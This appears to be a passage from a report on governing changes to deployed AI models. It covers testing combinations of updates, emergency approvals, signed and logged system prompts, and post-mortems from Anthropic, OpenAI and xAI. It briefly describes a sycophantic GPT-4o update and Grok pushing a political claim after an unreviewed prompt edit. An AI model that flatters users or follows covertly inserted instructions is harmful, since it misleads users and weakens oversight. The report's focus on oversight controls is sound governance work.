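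A company could make warnings harder to overrule. For instance, if an expert tester objects, the approver might have to write down a reason for continuing and get the agreement of someone with no usage target. This would take time. If testers objected to one in five of the imaginary company's thirty weekly updates, six a week would need the extra agreement, and most of the objections might turn out to be unimportant. But the rule would have given the Model Behavior team's warning more weight.

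### Counting the combinations

Ten changes can interact in 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and also in larger groups. Each change is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. Excluding the empty group and the ten with a single change leaves 1,013 combinations of two or more. The imaginary company's thirty weekly updates would have 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations.

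The company doesn't have to test them all, because users receive only the combination it releases. It can approve each change separately and then test the finished version once. If that version fails, engineers can run ten more tests, each with a different change removed. In the example with three new rewards, removing any one of them would stop the flattery, so the engineers would identify all three. The method fails if two changes each cause the fault independently, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

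The company could also release the changes one after another, testing each together with those already released. The tenth test would then cover all ten changes. This suits prompt edits better than changes to training, because each training change might need a new training run.

Staged release makes combinations more common. If the company releases ten changes at the same time, each to a separately chosen random group of users, up to 1,024 versions of the product could be in use at once, and a user who complains might have any of them.

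Dividing approval between tiers can leave nobody responsible for checking how changes work together. Suppose the head of customer service approves the tone edit on Monday, after testing it on the current model. On Wednesday the executives approve the retrained model, after testing it with last week's prompt. Both approvers followed the rules, but nobody tested the new prompt with the new model. The retrained model follows instructions more strictly, so when the new prompt asks for short replies, the model leaves out a warning that policyholders need.

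Programmes partly address the problem of combined changes through a change control board, which reviews requests together. An AI company could add a technical rule that each approval applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, filters and permissions. If another team changed any of these before the release, the software would require a new test.

### Anthropic's overlapping faults

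Anthropic has published two post-mortems in which one change worsened or hid the effects of another. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in August and September 2025 in the systems that run its models. The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to a model called Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine adjustment to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. This sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of the model's requests.

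The adjustment might well have qualified as a standard change in IT, which staff can repeat without asking for approval each time. Anyone assessing it would have assumed that the rest of the system was working. But what programme managers would call the baseline already contained a fault that nobody knew about, so even a careful assessment could have been wrong.

Another of the faults came from removing an old workaround. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a deeper fault in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results.

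Anthropic's usual precautions included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. The tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers had trouble reproducing what users reported because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

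Users of Claude Code complained of another decline in spring 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default for how long the model reasons, added the line that shortened its answers and, on 26 March, changed how the software handled idle sessions. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, so that the session would resume faster. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude gradually lost the record of why it was doing things.

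The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find. One changed how the software displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions engineers checked. The engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

The bug and the lower reasoning default were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April and affected the same two models. The prompt edit followed on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the edit for weeks and found no decline, but later concluded that it had harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers found this by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, much like the method described above for ten changes.

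Anthropic then announced tighter controls on changes to Claude Code:

- Every edit to the system prompt would go through a broad set of tests on each model.
- Engineers would continue to remove lines to measure what each one does.
- New software would make prompt edits easier to review and audit.
- Edits written for one model would apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable would get a longer trial, wider tests and a gradual release.
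- More staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

These measures treat a prompt edit as seriously as a code change, but none gives senior staff a larger role in approval. That seems reasonable, since weeks of tests had turned up nothing that would have given an executive reason to object to the word limit.

### When there is no time to ask

An update may already be in use when someone notices that it is harmful, and waiting for the normal approver prolongs the harm. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 of the imaginary company's 10 million daily conversations. About 400 conversations go wrong if someone can approve a fix within an hour, compared with 70,000 if the company has to wait a week for a committee.

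ITIL allows faster approval for emergencies, and Crossrail let two directors approve urgent changes between meetings. The procedure below is this report's own version for AI models:

1. Two people are on call at all hours, one an engineer and the other responsible for safety. They can approve an emergency fix if both agree.
2. The fix must be narrow. They may restore an earlier version, delete an instruction, add one that restrains the model, tighten a filter or withdraw a permission. They may not add an ability or loosen a safeguard.
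3. They record the harm, the exact change and the time, and keep the old version.
4. The person who would normally have approved the change reviews it within two working days.
5. The emergency approval expires after a week unless that person confirms it.

Automatically deleting an expired fix could bring back the original harm. Anthropic's workaround shows that even removing a fix deliberately can expose another fault. When an emergency approval expires, the software should therefore alert an executive and leave the fix in place until someone has tested the system without it.

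OpenAI responded to the sycophantic update in a similar order, making a quick edit to the system prompt on Sunday night before the full rollback. Because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the scheme for sorting updates by kind and reach would have sent the prompt edit to the executives for approval. The emergency procedure would have let the two people on call approve it at once. OpenAI hasn't said who approved it.

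The post-mortem also doesn't mention whether OpenAI removed the emergency instructions after the rollback. The instructions were a response to HH's behaviour and could have affected the older model differently. Reviewers could have checked for this on Tuesday or Wednesday.

Such a review could also have checked whether the older model was good enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. OpenAI introduced a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

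After an emergency rollback, the company should test the restored version for the fault that caused the emergency, because it is easy to assume that a version is safe if someone once approved it. A sycophancy test would probably have shown that OpenAI's rollback was only a partial repair. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, but OpenAI didn't yet have one in its release process.

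Faster approval would have shortened the incidents in the post-mortems only slightly, because noticing and understanding a fault took much longer than getting permission to fix it.

| Change | Start | Fix or rollback began | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong Claude servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Lower reasoning default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
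| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Word limit in Claude Code's prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |

Teams could also use the emergency procedure to avoid ordinary review. A team that wants its new filter in use by Friday might call it urgent. The company can discourage this by publishing internally how many emergency changes each team makes, and by having someone outside the team check whether each one was a real emergency. The limits on what counts as a narrow fix also help, because they prevent a team from using the emergency route to launch a feature.

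### The Grok edit that avoided review

On Crossrail, designers sometimes issued amended drawings before the programme had approved the change. At xAI, somebody changed a public chatbot's instructions without the required review.

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users had asked about something else, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI traced this to a change made to Grok's system prompt at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and violated its policies and values, and that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes.

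xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, or say what had happened to the staff involved.

The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so a written rule had already failed once. Whatever xAI did after that, someone could still alter the live prompt without review three months later.

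xAI at least partly kept its promise to publish the prompts. Newsday was soon able to quote from them, including an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July users could see and criticise a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. But publication was incomplete, since xAI blamed that month's antisemitic posts partly on a line it had never published.

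Outsiders have much less evidence about the promised checks. A published prompt shows its wording but not who approved it. Reviewers may have approved the July lines, or someone may have bypassed review again. Publication also can't replace approval, because the public can object only after Grok has started following the new instructions.

### Making review hard to avoid

A company can build its approval rule into the software, so that an unapproved prompt cannot reach users in the ordinary way. For a system prompt, this could work as follows:

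1. The prompt is a file in a shared store that keeps every earlier version. Nobody can edit the live copy directly.
2. An employee proposes new wording. The store accepts it only after a second authorised person has approved that exact text. If the author changes a word afterwards, the approval lapses.
3. The release software computes a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if any character changes, and signs it with a secret key that no employee can read.
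4. The servers load a prompt only if its signature is valid.
5. A separate log records the text, the author, the approver and the time. Staff can add entries but can't alter or delete them.
6. Every few minutes, another program compares the fingerprint of the prompt in use with the approved one, and alerts the people on call if they differ.

Under this design, an employee working alone at 3:15 a.m. could propose an edit but not release it. If the employee bypassed the servers' check, the comparison would raise an alarm within minutes. xAI hasn't explained how someone avoided its review, so we can't tell which step would have stopped the May edit.

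The same controls can cover filters, permissions and model weights, but they need to cover every place where instructions can enter the system. A company that protects its main prompt might still let engineers add text through a settings page or a program that assembles the final instructions. The fingerprint should therefore cover all the instructions the model receives, except the user's messages and other text that changes with each conversation.

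Two-person approval also depends on the second person reading the edit. Two colleagues who approve dozens of each other's changes a week may stop looking closely. Assigning reviewers at random makes this less likely, although a random reviewer may know less about the product. The rule also can't stop two people who agree to break it, which is one reason to have another team control the log and the alarm.

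### When the person avoiding review is senior

These controls are weakest against the most senior people. A senior manager may be able to switch off the approval rule from an administrator account, or tell someone else to do it. A junior engineer whose chief executive asks for a quick approval at night may feel unable to refuse. Tiered approval makes this worse because staff are used to treating a senior person's agreement as final.

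Nothing xAI has published shows whether a junior or senior person made the May edit. A critic quoted by Newsday raised the wider concern that the people in charge of such systems can easily manipulate "the version of truth" the systems give.

A company that wants its rule to bind senior staff can require two-person approval for everyone, including executives. When an executive makes an edit, the second approver should come from outside that executive's chain of command. Switching off the rule should also require two people and automatically alert a board committee. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, which would bind even the chief executive, have a similar aim.

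The emergency procedure also helps here. An executive who sees a model causing harm at night may have a good reason to act quickly, but that does not justify acting alone if two people on call can approve a fix within minutes.

Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped the sycophantic update, because OpenAI's decision-makers acted within their authority. Jackson credits OpenAI for later withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues more broadly that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

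An outside approver would have no usage target and would not work for the chief executive. But it would depend largely on the company for information, as the American nuclear regulator did when its inspectors accepted the San Onofre paperwork. It also couldn't examine thirty updates a week from every developer. Outside approval is therefore more practical for a retrained default model than for prompt edits, so an edit like the one to Grok would still depend on the company's own controls.
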